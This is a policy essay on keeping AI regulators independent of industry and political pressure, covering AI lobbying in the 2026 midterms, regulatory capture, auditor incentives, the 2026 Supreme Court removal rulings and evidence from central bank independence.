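Other large sums achieved little in November. Two committees that support the industry spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham's Senate campaign in South Carolina, and she lost, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Such support may even have become a disadvantage for some candidates. Jeff Hauser of the Revolving Door Project, which opposes corporate influence in politics, said candidates did not want Leading the Future's support because AI had become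 so unpopular. Newmoney's *Γιατί το super PAC της AI δεν καταφέρνει να επηρεάσει την πολιτική*, which quotes him, also reports that Brockman and his wife cancelled a second donation of $25 million after OpenAI employees objected.

Election results may understate the influence of this spending, because a legislator who saw $8.3 million spent to defeat Bores might avoid writing a similar bill. In late 2025, shortly after the advertisements against Bores began, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, was reportedly considering a weaker RAISE Act, according to Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight*. The timing suggests that the advertisements may have influenced her, but she had other reasons to hesitate, and companies were also lobbying her state in the usual ways.

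Promises of growth can influence politicians without any payment. *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025) reports that Leading the Future argued the RAISE Act would slow American progress and help China win the race for AI leadership. Local jobs and investment can also influence politicians. A committee backed by Meta spent more than $1.2 million on state primaries in Texas, where the company has data centres and officials disagree about regulating them (The Texas Tribune, 2026). A politician whose district gains construction work from a data centre has a reason to help its owner even without a contribution. But this depends on voters wanting the data centre, and by November 2026 many didn't.

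The leaders of an independent agency don't need campaign donations or a district's votes. Companies can still influence the agency through the legislators who write its budget and confirm its leaders, but they have to persuade many people instead of one minister.

### A race between learning and lobbying

If an industry's political power grows over time, a government that waits to regulate it may no longer be able to. Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, describes this as a race. With an established technology, the government could impose the right rules before the industry became powerful, but nobody yet knows what the right rules for AI are. Policymakers learn about the harms mainly by watching people use the technology, so they learn faster as the industry grows. But growth also gives the industry more power to block the rules they choose.

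Slowing the industry's growth therefore may not help. If learning and political power both depend only on the industry's size, slower growth delays both without changing the outcome. The outcome depends on how much political power each unit of growth brings. Callander lists four sources of that power: the number of votes in the industry and its supply chain, public sympathy for its message, its money, and whether its supporters live where their votes count most. AI companies have plenty of money, but the 2026 midterms suggest they have little public sympathy.

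Callander also warns that the first companies to enter a market are the first to gain political power. They can use it to lobby for technical standards that suit their methods, and later entrants may copy those methods to avoid a political fight. Society might then never discover whether a different approach to building AI would have been better or safer.

One of his remedies is to separate markets from politics by having an independent agency regulate AI. Legislators can still overrule such an agency, but in the United States they usually need a supermajority in the Senate to do it. An industry that becomes powerful after the agency is created would therefore struggle to get the agency's powers removed. A badly designed agency would also be hard to change, so legislators would have to get more of the design right at the start.

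Callander accepts that the industry might capture the agency instead. To make this less likely, he prefers a new agency that deals only with AI. When several existing agencies have overlapping powers, companies can look for the most sympathetic one. He asks what the finance industry would look like if the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had been created before the abuses of the 2000s rather than after. Legislators would also have to decide whether lawyers, economists or engineers should run the new agency, since each group would probably judge the evidence differently.

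His other remedy is to shape the industry so that no company has every source of political power. The government could, for example, keep the companies with the most money separate from those with the most employees and the most popular products. Competing companies might also reveal more to policymakers as they lobbied against one another. But in Callander and Li's (2024) model, developers are less willing to reveal what they know about harms when competition is stronger.

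The argument is theoretical, and the midterms only partly support it. AI companies spent more than ever, as the argument predicts, but public opposition also grew. An industry can lose political strength as it expands if more people come to dislike its effects. The race is therefore winnable for longer than Callander's model suggests, although voters were mostly reacting to data centres and jobs, not to dangerous models.

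### What an agency needs from the companies it regulates

AI companies have most of the information that agencies need. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, observes that officials who work with a company's engineers every week and can't measure the risks themselves find it hard not to defer to them.

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), an early study of how this happens with AI, Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy specialists. Fifteen described companies setting the agenda, or influencing which problems the government considers. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned control of information. The specialists mostly feared that capture would lead to weak rules or none. The interviews show what informed people worried about, but they don't measure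 how often companies succeed. They also took place before the record spending of 2026.

Companies can also try to influence US agencies through written comments, which are public and which anyone may submit when an agency plans a new rule. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. Universities, civil society groups, trade associations and government bodies cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did in comments of the same length. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles. These results are evidence against the idea that companies were overwhelming officials with technical material in their comments.

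Businesses were also no more likely than other groups to cite their own work. 38 commenters, from several kinds of organization, made 55% of all such citations. Trade associations, which usually speak for companies, cited laws and government documents far more often than companies did, which may reflect a division of labour between them.

This is evidence against capture through written comments, but it measures what people sent, not what officials believed. Earlier research reviewed by Tran and colleagues found that businesses influence final rules more than other commenters do. Companies' main advantage is knowledge that nobody else can cite, such as unpublished test results. A company that can present those results in a private meeting may not bother to cite research in a public comment.

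The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when a regulator relies on a company's own engineers. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let selected Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the plane on its behalf. Boeing had added software called MCAS, which could push the plane's nose down without a pilot's command and relied on a single sensor at a time. Boeing made MCAS considerably more powerful during development, but the FAA group that set pilot training requirements did not learn this in time and agreed to leave MCAS out of them. False sensor readings triggered MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and the crashes killed 346 people.

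In a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived that group. Pressure inside the company was also part of the problem. The House transportation committee's final report on the aircraft (2020) cites a 2016 survey in which 39% of the Boeing employees who did certification work for the FAA reported undue pressure.

The FAA's officials did not have the information, so nobody had to bribe them to keep quiet. Greater independence from politicians would probably have made little difference. The FAA had the authority to refuse the aircraft, but it would have needed its own engineers who understood how the software had changed.

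AI overseers could easily end up in the same position if they come to rely on help such as the computing power and research teams that Anthropic has promised. *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) proposes an industry-funded standards body in which employees on loan from the developers would help write the rules for audits. These employees would know what to look for, but they would also have a reason to favor the companies they would be returning to.

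Unlike the FAA, which would have to build an aircraft, government testers can run their own experiments once they have access to a model. They lose this advantage if the developer gives them a different version from the one it later releases, or tells them too little about how the model works.

### Hiring the regulator's staff

An agency could reduce its dependence on companies by hiring more experts, but it would have to compete with the companies for them. The top salary on the main US civil service scale was $195,200 in 2025. The Wall Street Journal reported at the end of that year that OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee, almost eight times as much, not counting salaries. The awards vary widely between employees, and stock in a private company may lose its value. Even so, pay would draw few specialists to a government job.

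Legislators can narrow the pay gap between regulators and AI developers by giving a regulator its own pay scale. Financial regulators such as the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) already have their own, which are more generous than the ordinary government scale. An independent AI regulator could have one too, but matching the developers' pay would be extremely expensive, so many of its staff would probably leave for the industry after a few years. Economists call this the revolving door, and they disagree about how it affects officials while they are still in government.

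In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that US patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. Much of this leniency extended to other firms that might have hired them. Later inventors cited the extra patents less often, which suggests that the examiners had approved weaker inventions and hadn't simply gone to work for the best firms.

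Ed deHaan, Simi Kedia and colleagues found nearly the opposite in *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015). They followed the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts. Lawyers who later joined firms that defend companies against the SEC had generally been tougher while at the agency. Their cases brought in more money and were more likely to name a chief executive as a defendant. They also found some signs of leniency among lawyers based in Washington.

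The two findings are compatible if employers want different things. A law firm can see from a public trial that an SEC lawyer is good at the job, so SEC lawyers can advertise their skill by being tough. A patent examiner makes many small decisions that outsiders rarely notice, and a generous decision can be a favour to a prospective employer. Career concerns can therefore make officials tougher or more lenient, depending on who is watching and what they can see.

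An AI developer would probably like to hire someone who found a dangerous flaw that its own team had missed, which should encourage government testers to look hard. The official who decides whether the flaw is serious enough to delay a release can do the developer a favour by letting the release go ahead, and the developer may later reward that official with a job. A waiting period before joining a developer therefore makes more sense for these officials than for testers. Applying it to testers as well would make them even harder to recruit.

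AI companies can also influence a regulator through its funding. Ball notes that the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls on AI chips, has had too little money and outdated computer systems, even though both parties in Congress have often supported its mission. A company that can't persuade an agency to be lenient may thus get much the same result by persuading Congress to keep it underfunded. Fees from developers would remove that risk. Thomas reports that FINRA, which regulates US stockbrokers, raises $1.3 billion a year from its industry, almost as much as the SEC's whole budget. Fees are safest when the law fixes them, because a company that could withhold its payment could pressure the regulator by threatening to do so.

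### Who pays the checker

Governments often leave the checking to private firms. The best evidence on how payment affects these firms comes from an experiment on factory audits in India, which Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. The state of Gujarat required many polluting factories to have an outside auditor measure their emissions every year, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

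The experiment covered 473 factories over two years. About half of them, chosen at random, carried on as before. For the rest, the researchers and the state's pollution regulator changed the system in several ways:

- The regulator assigned auditors to factories at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Other engineers repeated a random sample of the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their reports matched the repeated measurements.

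Under the old system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit, whatever the factory actually emitted. They reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particulates, when the true figure was 59%. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory was within the limits. The factories responded by polluting less, and the worst polluters made the biggest cuts.

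Many auditing firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the false reports did not come from a lack of skill. The researchers introduced most of the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. But it is still unusually strong evidence that a checker's incentives can determine both what the government is told and what the companies do.

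Several proposals for AI resemble the old Gujarat system. LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* points out that under the FRONTIER Act and similar plans, developers would typically select and pay the licensed verifiers that assess them. The auditors that six developers promised to hire under the White House accord would have the same conflict of interest. A verifier that failed a major developer could lose much of its income, because it has so few potential clients.

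Supporters of private verifiers answer that developers would have a reason to choose strict ones. In Ball's proposal, developers who accept private oversight gain protection from some lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. The government can withdraw its approval from a lax verifier, and every developer using that verifier could then lose its protection. But the threat works only if the government can tell which verifiers are lax. Gujarat's auditors also needed a licence, and this didn't make them honest.

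The government would therefore have to check some of the results itself. Thomas objects that it would duplicate the verifiers' work. A regulator could limit this duplication by retesting only a few models, just as engineers in the Indian experiment repeated only a sample of the measurements. It could also assign the verifiers at random and pay them a fixed amount from a compulsory fee. Random assignment would protect less than it did in Gujarat, because with only a handful of developers and verifiers, a verifier could expect to meet the same developer again soon. The fixed payment and the repeated tests would still help.

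LawAI prefers compulsory liability insurance. A developer would still choose its insurer, but an insurer that ignored a danger would have to pay for some of the damage. LawAI explains in a separate post that insurers also gain from preventing accidents once they have sold a policy. If they reduce risks in general, they can attract more customers with lower premiums. Car insurers, for example, have offered safety training and monitored how their customers drive.

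Insurers limit how much they will pay, which weakens this approach. Thomas notes that the pool of private nuclear insurers in the United States offers policies of only $500 million. Suppose an AI developer had the same cover, and its model could cause $50 billion of damage. A safeguard that cut the yearly chance of this disaster from 1% to 0.5% would save the public $250 million a year on average, but it would save the insurer only $2.5 million. If the safeguard cost $10 million a year, the insurer would have no financial reason to insist on it.

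Insurers also struggle to assess AI risks. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* argues that they can't observe which models their customers use or whether promised controls exist. Cyber insurance took roughly 20 years to mature, and even then insurers had no good way to verify what customers told them. Insurance therefore seems better suited to frequent, moderate harms than to catastrophes, for which a checker assigned and paid by a public body is the stronger option.

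### Pressure for stricter rules

So far, the influence has mostly favoured leniency, but some groups would gain from a stricter regulator. Ball thinks a central AI regulator would attract lobbying from people whose work AI threatens, such as lawyers, doctors and teachers. They could ask it to slow down new models or to require a licensed human to review an AI system's work. A regulator with power over every frontier model would give these groups one place to apply pressure.

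In *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*, an earlier Hyperdimensional post, Ball imagines how this might happen. A state creates an agency to prevent catastrophes, but no catastrophe seems close, and the staff want to show they are useful. Meanwhile, parents start teaching their children at home with AI, and public schools begin to close. Teachers' unions complain to legislators, who ask the agency for help because it is the one with expertise in frontier models. The agency has no power over education, so it reexamines the developer's safety paperwork and finds it inadequate. The legislators reward it with more staff and wider powers.

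The scenario is plausible, but it is as much an argument against political influence as against a central regulator. The unions pressure legislators, and the agency gives in because the legislators control its budget and powers. Secure funding would make it easier for the agency to refuse, and so would a precise legal mandate. A program that teaches algebra, for example, would be unlikely to meet the damage threshold in Anthropic's draft bill. Ball accepts that these pressures would arise under any form of regulation.

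He would leave disputes between professions and consumers to legislatures, because these disputes are more about conflicting interests than technical facts. This is sensible, but teachers' unions and medical associations also make campaign contributions, so legislators would be at least as exposed to their influence as to that of AI companies.

Established AI companies may want strict rules too, if the rules hurt their rivals more. Suppose complying with a safety law costs $20 million a year. A developer that spends $2 billion a year would need 1% of its budget to comply, while one that spends $50 million would need 40%. Stigler thought industries often seek regulation to keep competitors out, and Callander expects the first AI companies to lobby for standards that favour their own methods.

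Ball doubts that this is the main danger, because technology companies have rarely lobbied for such barriers in recent decades. Thomas also thinks the risk is modest at the frontier, because training a model there already costs billions of dollars and compliance would add little. Their argument is convincing for direct competitors of OpenAI or Anthropic, but weaker for smaller companies and for developers who publish their models for anyone to download, if the rules cover them.

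Anthropic's support for regulation is therefore hard to interpret. The company may sincerely believe that AI is dangerous, and it may also expect to cope with strict rules better than its competitors. An overseer can evaluate a proposed rule without knowing which motive is stronger. It can ask whether the rule would reduce a risk it has measured itself, and whether another rule would reduce that risk as much while costing less for companies that didn't help write the proposal.

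## How law makes a regulator independent, and how governments undo it

The law that creates a regulator can protect it from pressure by politicians and companies. Each protection blocks a particular kind of pressure, but governments have found ways around all of them.

### Six protections and their weak points

Appointment rules make it harder for a leader to fill a regulator with loyalists. The Senate must confirm all five members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition and consumer law, and no more than three may come from one party, according to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026). The president had even less control over appointments at the Second Bank of the United States, an early central bank. He appointed only five of its 25 directors, and private shareholders chose the rest, according to the Supreme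 Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026).

Such rules don't keep partisans out. Justice Neil Gorsuch's concurring opinion in the Supreme Court case *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) describes William Humphrey's 1925 appointment to the FTC. Humphrey had given up his seat in Congress for a failed Senate bid, and his main qualification seems to have been loyalty to the Republican Party. He also had close ties to lumber companies that the commission had recently investigated.

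Long, staggered terms slow a government's takeover of a regulator. The seven governors of the Federal Reserve serve for 14 years, and one term ends every two years. If everyone served a full term, a president would not have appointed a majority until the eighth year in office. The FTC's members serve for seven years, so a president can fill about three of the five seats in a single term. Staggering works less well when members leave early, because the president can fill their seats without waiting for their terms to end. Lisa Cook, for example, first joined the Federal Reserve board in 2022 to finish the last two years of someone else's term. A president can also try to persuade members to resign.

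Removal protection allows the president to dismiss an official only for stated causes. It blocks the threat of dismissal, which can influence a regulator even if nobody carries it out, although a determined president can still look for a misstep to cite as a cause. The Supreme Court said in Cook's case that a governor who knew that any alleged misstep could become a pretext for removal would have this in mind when deciding how to vote.

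A separate budget stops legislators from cutting off a regulator's funding, but the regulator's own leaders can still do so. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve, without an annual vote in Congress. In February 2025 its acting director, Russell Vought, told the Federal Reserve that the bureau would not request its next payment. Congress then lowered the limit on what the bureau could request.

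A regulator that can make binding rules doesn't have to wait for a minister to act on its advice. Politicians can take back some control by insisting on seeing draft rules. Executive Order 14215, from February 2025, requires independent agencies to send their major rules to the White House for review. It exempts the Federal Reserve's monetary policy but not its supervision of banks.

If a regulator can publish without permission, ministers can't hide its unwelcome findings. Politicians give up little power by allowing this, because they still make the decisions. But they may try to stop the regulator from producing the findings at all. In September 2022, the British government announced large tax cuts without asking the Office for Budget Responsibility, its independent forecaster, for a forecast. In 2024, Parliament required the office to assess major fiscal plans even if the Treasury doesn't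 ask.

Publishing unwelcome findings is also risky for an agency head whom a political leader can dismiss. President Trump fired the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics in August 2025, hours after it released weak employment figures. The head of an AI testing body could be fired in the same way if the law gave the body a right to publish but didn't protect its head from removal. A government could also classify the body's results or fail to give it access to a model.

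### Scoring independence on paper

Political scientists score these protections to compare agencies. *Policy Credibility and Delegation to Independent Regulatory Agencies* (Gilardi, 2002) adapts a method from research on central banks. Its questions cover five areas: the agency's head, its board, its relations with government and parliament, its finances and organization, and its powers. Each answer scores between 0 and 1. For example, a term of more than eight years scores 1, while a four-year term scores 0.4. An agency scores 0.67 if the government can dismiss its head only for reasons unrelated to policy, and 0 if the government can dismiss the head at will. Gilardi averages the answers within each area and then averages the five areas.

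Equal weights can hide a large change. Suppose an agency loses removal protection for both its head and its board. Dismissal is one of six questions in each of those two areas, so the agency's overall score falls by

2 × (0.67 / 6) / 5 ≈ 0.04.

An agency could thus look almost as independent as before, even though the government could now dismiss everyone who runs it.

Hanretty and Koop (2013), in *Shall the Law Set Them Free?*, tested whether formal independence leads to actual independence in Western European regulatory agencies. They used data on the appointment of chief executives as a proxy for actual independence. Formal independence was an important influence, as were the strength of the rule of law and the number of veto players (people or bodies who must agree before a policy can change). The same statute can therefore protect a regulator better in one country than in another.

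*De Facto Independence after Delegation* (Maggetti 2007) found that formal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for independence in practice. *The Politicization of Regulatory Agencies* (Ennser-Jedenastik 2016) examined 700 senior appointments in 16 West European countries and found that people with ties to a governing party were more likely to get the job when the agency had more formal independence. A government that can't instruct or dismiss a regulator has more reason to appoint an ally. The ally may still act independently, as many judges do, so these appointments are better evidence of what governments want than of how regulators decide.

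### Does delegation only move the problem?

The case for Rogoff's strict delegate rested on the assumption that the government would leave the delegate alone. McCallum (1995), in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central-Bank Independence*, objects to this kind of assumption in the case of contracts that tie a central banker's pay to inflation. The government has to enforce the contract, and it still has the same reason to let inflation rise. McCallum asks why a government that could not be trusted to keep a promise about inflation would keep one about the contract. On this view, delegation moves the commitment problem without solving it.

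In the earlier AI illustration, the politician could gain 0.5 by breaking a promise of strict regulation that everyone believed. If the politician has handed the decision to an absolutely strict regulator, dismissing the regulator brings the same gain. If there is no penalty for dismissal, the politician will do it, everyone will foresee this, and the loss will be 2, as it was without a delegate. If the penalty to the politician is more than 0.5, the regulator stays and people can believe the promise.

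The reply to McCallum is therefore that it is harder for a government to break a law openly than to change a policy quietly. A minister who controls releases directly can relax a safety standard through individual decisions that few people notice. Changing a statute takes time, which gives opponents a chance to object, and dismissing a protected official is likely to bring a lawsuit and press coverage. Hanretty and Koop's results fit this reply, because courts and veto players make such a law harder to break.

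McCallum's objection still applies when the temptation is unusually strong. A cost of 0.5 protects a regulator against ordinary pressure but not against a president who believes one delayed model will lose a war or an election. The cost can also fall over time. The Second Bank's independence had made it a target, and in 1832 Andrew Jackson vetoed a bill to renew its charter and then easily won re-election.

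### The Supreme Court's two decisions of June 2026

The consequences of dismissing a regulator also depend on whether courts consider its protection from removal valid. For about 90 years, American agencies relied on *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 case about the same William Humphrey. President Franklin Roosevelt had dismissed him without giving a legal cause, and the Supreme Court ruled against Roosevelt. It reasoned that the FTC's work was mainly "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial", so its members did not exercise the president's executive power.

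In March 2025, President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic members, including Rebecca Slaughter. He did not accuse them of misconduct but told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court sided with him 6–3 and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, who must be able to remove the people who exercise it for him. He identified three of the FTC's powers as executive: making rules with the force of law, enforcing them through its own hearings, and suing companies in federal court.

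This ruling would almost certainly apply to an AI commission that could block a release, because Roberts treats enforcing a law "against private parties" as an exercise of executive power. The commission could still have voted to keep Claude Fable 5 on the market, but the president could then have replaced the members who voted that way.

Roberts also disputed that independence takes politics out of regulation. He argued that agencies protected from the president tend to become more obedient to Congress, and that voters no longer know whom to blame for regulatory decisions. These are reasonable worries about an AI regulator, though companies would probably find Congress harder to win over than a single president.

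Gorsuch agreed with the result but pointed out that the president now controls broad powers that Congress gave these agencies when it expected them to be independent. A president would probably veto any attempt by Congress to take those powers back. Legislators who create an AI regulator should therefore assume that a president they distrust may one day direct it.

On the same day, the Supreme Court protected the Federal Reserve by five votes to four. Trump had tried to dismiss Cook in August 2025 over allegations that she made false statements on mortgage applications before joining the board. She denies wrongdoing. The Court held that judges can review a president's reasons, that "cause" sets a substantial threshold, and that she was entitled to notice and a chance to respond. She could stay in office while her case continued.

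Roberts made the familiar economic argument that governments often prefer short-term gains to long-term growth, so people must be able to trust that monetary policy is out of government hands. But the Federal Reserve's constitutional exception rests on history. The First and Second Banks of the United States were largely free of presidential control, and the Court treated the Federal Reserve as their successor. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) describes this as the only exception so far and suggests that the Court may look for similar founding-era examples in future cases. AI regulation has no obvious 18th-century precedent, so even a convincing economic case for an independent AI regulator might fail in court.

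Cook's position remains insecure. In October 2026, Trump created a committee to consider whether there was cause to remove her. Its three members all hold posts in his administration, and it scheduled a closed hearing for 14 December, according to Ballard Spahr's *Trump Committee To Hold Hearing On Possible Removal Of Lisa D. Cook* (2026). In a letter quoted in CBS News' *Fed's Lisa Cook won't participate in White House hearing without changes*, her lawyer, Abbe Lowell, called the process a façade for a decision Trump had already made. He said she would not take part unless the White House addressed her concerns about fairness.

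The right to a hearing may not change the president's mind, but it has helped Cook keep her vote for well over a year after he first tried to dismiss her. It has also forced him to state his reasons in a form that judges can examine. The reply to McCallum relies on these obstacles to dismissal. An FTC commissioner no longer has that protection.

### What Congress could still give an AI regulator

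Congress can still choose among several weaker forms of independence:

| Arrangement | Legal position at the end of 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Commission with Senate confirmation, a quorum and supermajority votes, but no removal protection | Probably valid | The president can dismiss members or leave seats empty |
| Protected body that only tests models and reports to Congress | Left open, but probably valid | It can't delay a release |
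| Career testers whom their department can dismiss only for cause | Older cases support it, but the 2026 ruling may have weakened them | Their superiors answer to the president |
| Specialist court with protected judges | Left open | It decides only the cases that others bring |
| Ordinary federal court | Secure, because judges have life tenure | It also has to wait for a case, and may lack expertise |

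Procedural rules are the safest choice for a commission that can give orders. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned Congress's power to prescribe general procedures for agencies. For instance, Congress could require four votes out of five, so that three commissioners from the president's party would need a vote from outside it.

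The effect of such rules depends on what happens if the commission does nothing. If a developer can release a model unless the commission objects, a president who wants lenient regulation can make an objection impossible by dismissing two of the five members and leaving their seats empty. If a developer instead needs four votes for approval, the same dismissals block every release. Legislators could reduce these effects by giving the decision to a court when the commission lacks a quorum.

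A body that only tests and reports has the best chance of keeping removal protection. The Supreme Court said that Congress may create independent agencies to help with its own work, and it contrasted the power to sue with powers of "an investigative and informative nature", which can simply assist Congress. But a power to force developers to hand over their models might count as enforcing the law against private parties, so the body might have to rely on voluntary access or on Congress's own power to demand evidence.

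It is harder to tell how well the law protects testers inside an ordinary department from dismissal. Lawfare explains that under *Perkins*, a 19th-century case, Congress can restrict the dismissal of lower-ranking officers whom department heads appoint. The new ruling concerned only an agency's top officials, but Jones Day (2026) thinks it could be used to argue that the president can remove lower officers and civil servants too. Gillian Metzger, a Columbia law professor, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that some of the ruling's language was "exceptionally broad" and could give Trump direct control over virtually all federal employees. Until the courts decide, an expert who gives up a salary at an AI developer for a government post can't be sure how secure the new job is.

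A judge offers stronger protection, but only against some kinds of bias. Under Anthropic's draft bill, a judge could refuse to block a model if the Commerce Department were merely punishing a critic, though the judge could do nothing if the department chose not to bring a case against a friend.

States have more freedom, because the ruling interprets the president's powers under the federal Constitution. A state could still protect the members of its own AI commission if its constitution allows it. But Congress could pass a law that overrides the state's rules.

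### Softer levers in Britain

Ministers can replace a regulator's leader without a constitutional ruling if the leader can be persuaded to resign. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) investigates mergers and anticompetitive conduct in the United Kingdom. Ministers appoint its chair but can dismiss members only on grounds such as incapacity or misbehaviour. This is stronger formal legal protection than an FTC commissioner now has.

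In January 2025, the CMA's chair, Marcus Bokkerink, left about halfway through a five-year term. The government, which had been pressing regulators to do more for economic growth, replaced him temporarily with Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's British business. The chancellor, Rachel Reeves, said Bokkerink had made way for someone who shared the government's strategic direction. The change came three weeks after the CMA gained new powers over the largest technology companies.

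Because Bokkerink resigned, nobody had to prove misconduct and no court reviewed the decision. The government later asked the CMA, in a published "strategic steer", to give more weight to growth. The CMA doesn't have to obey it, but its leaders had just seen that a chair who disagreed with ministers could lose the job.

The replacement's effect on the CMA's decisions is harder to judge. The authority had announced a review of its approach to mergers in November 2024, before Bokkerink left, so it was already responding to ministers' speeches. The episode is good evidence that formal protection against removal can fail without anyone breaking the law, though only weak evidence that the new chair favoured technology companies.

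The British method is easier for a government than Trump's attempt to dismiss Cook, and a chair who wanted a quiet life or a future public appointment would find it hard to resist. But it works only if the chair agrees to go. Cook refused to resign, and she could then use the law to contest her dismissal.

### Letting politicians intervene in the open

An override clause gives politicians a legal way to overrule an independent body, usually on condition that they do it publicly. Lohmann (1992), in *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy*, shows why a government might want one. In her model, the government appoints a conservative central banker and can overrule the banker, but takes a fixed loss if it does. In normal times, that loss outweighs the benefit of overruling, so the banker acts independently. In a crisis, the banker gives way just enough to keep the government from overruling. The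 government gets some of the flexibility that a strict banker would otherwise deny it, without using the clause.

The AI illustration can show this with numbers. Suppose a wave of cyberattacks leaves growth 3 units below what the politician wants, and people expect no leniency from an absolutely strict regulator. With a leniency of x, the politician's loss is

(3 − x)² + x².

If the regulator chooses zero leniency, the politician's loss is 9. The politician's preferred leniency, 1.5, would reduce it to 4.5. If overruling the regulator adds 2 to the loss, the politician will still do it, because the total of 6.5 is less than 9. The regulator can prevent this by choosing a leniency of 0.5, which also brings the loss to 6.5, so the politician gains nothing by overruling. In a normal period, when the gap is only 1, overruling would reduce the loss by just 0.5 before adding the 2, so the regulator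 can choose zero without being overruled.

The best penalty for overruling the regulator is therefore moderate. With no penalty, the politician would get a leniency of 1.5 in the crisis but would also interfere in normal times. With a penalty above 4.5, the regulator could ignore the cyberattacks altogether. The example leaves out that people who expected frequent crises would also come to expect some leniency.

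The Bank of England Act 1998 contains a clause of this kind. It lets the Treasury issue an order directing the Bank on monetary policy if the public interest and "extreme economic circumstances" require it. The Treasury must first consult the governor, and must put the order before Parliament. The order lapses after 28 days unless both Houses approve it, and after three months in any case. The Treasury is not known to have used the power.

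Ministers openly overruled Britain's competition regulator in 2008. Lloyds TSB wanted to buy HBOS, a bank that was close to collapse, and the Office of Fair Trading, a predecessor of the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), found that the merger could harm competition. The government got Parliament's approval to make financial stability a legal ground for intervention, and then allowed the merger. Critics could see who had made the choice and why, and the regulator's finding stayed on the record.

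A similar clause for AI could let a minister release a model that the regulator had held back, for example to help hospitals defend themselves during an attack. The minister would have to publish the reasons, with any dangerous technical details removed, and get legislators' approval within a few weeks. Politicians who thought the regulator too lenient could use the same procedure to stop a release.

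The clause would work only if overruling the regulator were easier than replacing its leaders. A minister who could persuade the chair to resign would have little reason to defend an override in Parliament. In the United States, a president who can dismiss commissioners at will could avoid the procedure by replacing them with people who already agree with him.

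## What happened when other regulators were made independent

A regulator that politicians can't dismiss may still make no better decisions than they would. Researchers have looked for evidence by comparing countries with and without independent regulators, and in banking they have also studied two kinds of regulator that took turns examining the same banks. But governments choose which regulators to make independent and when, so a difference in results may come from whatever led to that choice rather than from independence.

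### Central banks and inflation

Central banks are the most studied case. In *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (1993), Alesina and Summers compared central banks' scores for legal independence with the economic records of 16 rich countries from the 1950s to the 1980s. Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent central banks, averaged inflation of about 3% a year. Spain and New Zealand, which had some of the least independent, averaged about 8%. Inflation also varied less in countries with more independent central banks, but they found little connection between independence and growth, unemployment or real interest rates.

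Surprisingly, independence had no visible downside. In Rogoff's model, a strict central banker does less to soften economic shocks, so employment should vary more. Sixteen countries may be too few to detect a modest effect. Politically controlled central banks may also have created booms and slumps of their own, which would hide the benefit of their greater flexibility.

The main reason to doubt the result is that a country's dislike of inflation could explain both its independent central bank and its low inflation. Levine and colleagues give the example of Germany, whose history had made it hostile to inflation before it set up a highly independent central bank in 1948. Britain made the Bank of England independent only after all its major parties agreed that low inflation was essential.

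Adam Posen developed the objection in *Why Central Bank Independence Does Not Cause Low Inflation* (1993), emphasizing banks and other lenders more than the general public. Lenders lose when inflation erodes the value of what borrowers owe them. If they are politically strong, they can get both low inflation and an independent central bank to defend it, but if they are weak, a law granting independence may change very little. Argentina fits this account, because its formally independent central bank governors have often left office when the government changed.

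The Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* similarly calls independence the proximate cause of low inflation, not the ultimate one. It also objects that the data mix periods of fixed and floating exchange rates. Until the early 1970s, most of these countries tied their currencies to the dollar. Such a country has to accept roughly the American inflation rate, however independent its central bank is by law, so about half of the period is a poor test of independence.

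A sudden change within one country is more informative. In May 1997, days after winning the election, the new British government gave the Bank of England control of interest rates, which few investors had expected. Gürkaynak, Levin and Swanson, in *Does Inflation Targeting Anchor Long-Run Inflation Expectations?* (2010), used the gap between ordinary and inflation-linked government bonds to infer what investors expected inflation to be many years later. These expectations moved in response to important economic news before 1997 but largely stopped doing so afterwards, which suggests that investors believed the Bank would keep inflation near its target.

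The British public can't have come to dislike inflation much more within a few days, so Posen's objection is weaker here. But investors were learning about a new government at the same time, and its promise of economic caution may have reassured them too.

A comparison of AI regulators across countries would have the same weakness as the early central bank studies. A country that fears AI might both create an independent regulator and treat new models cautiously, but it might have been just as cautious with a minister in charge.

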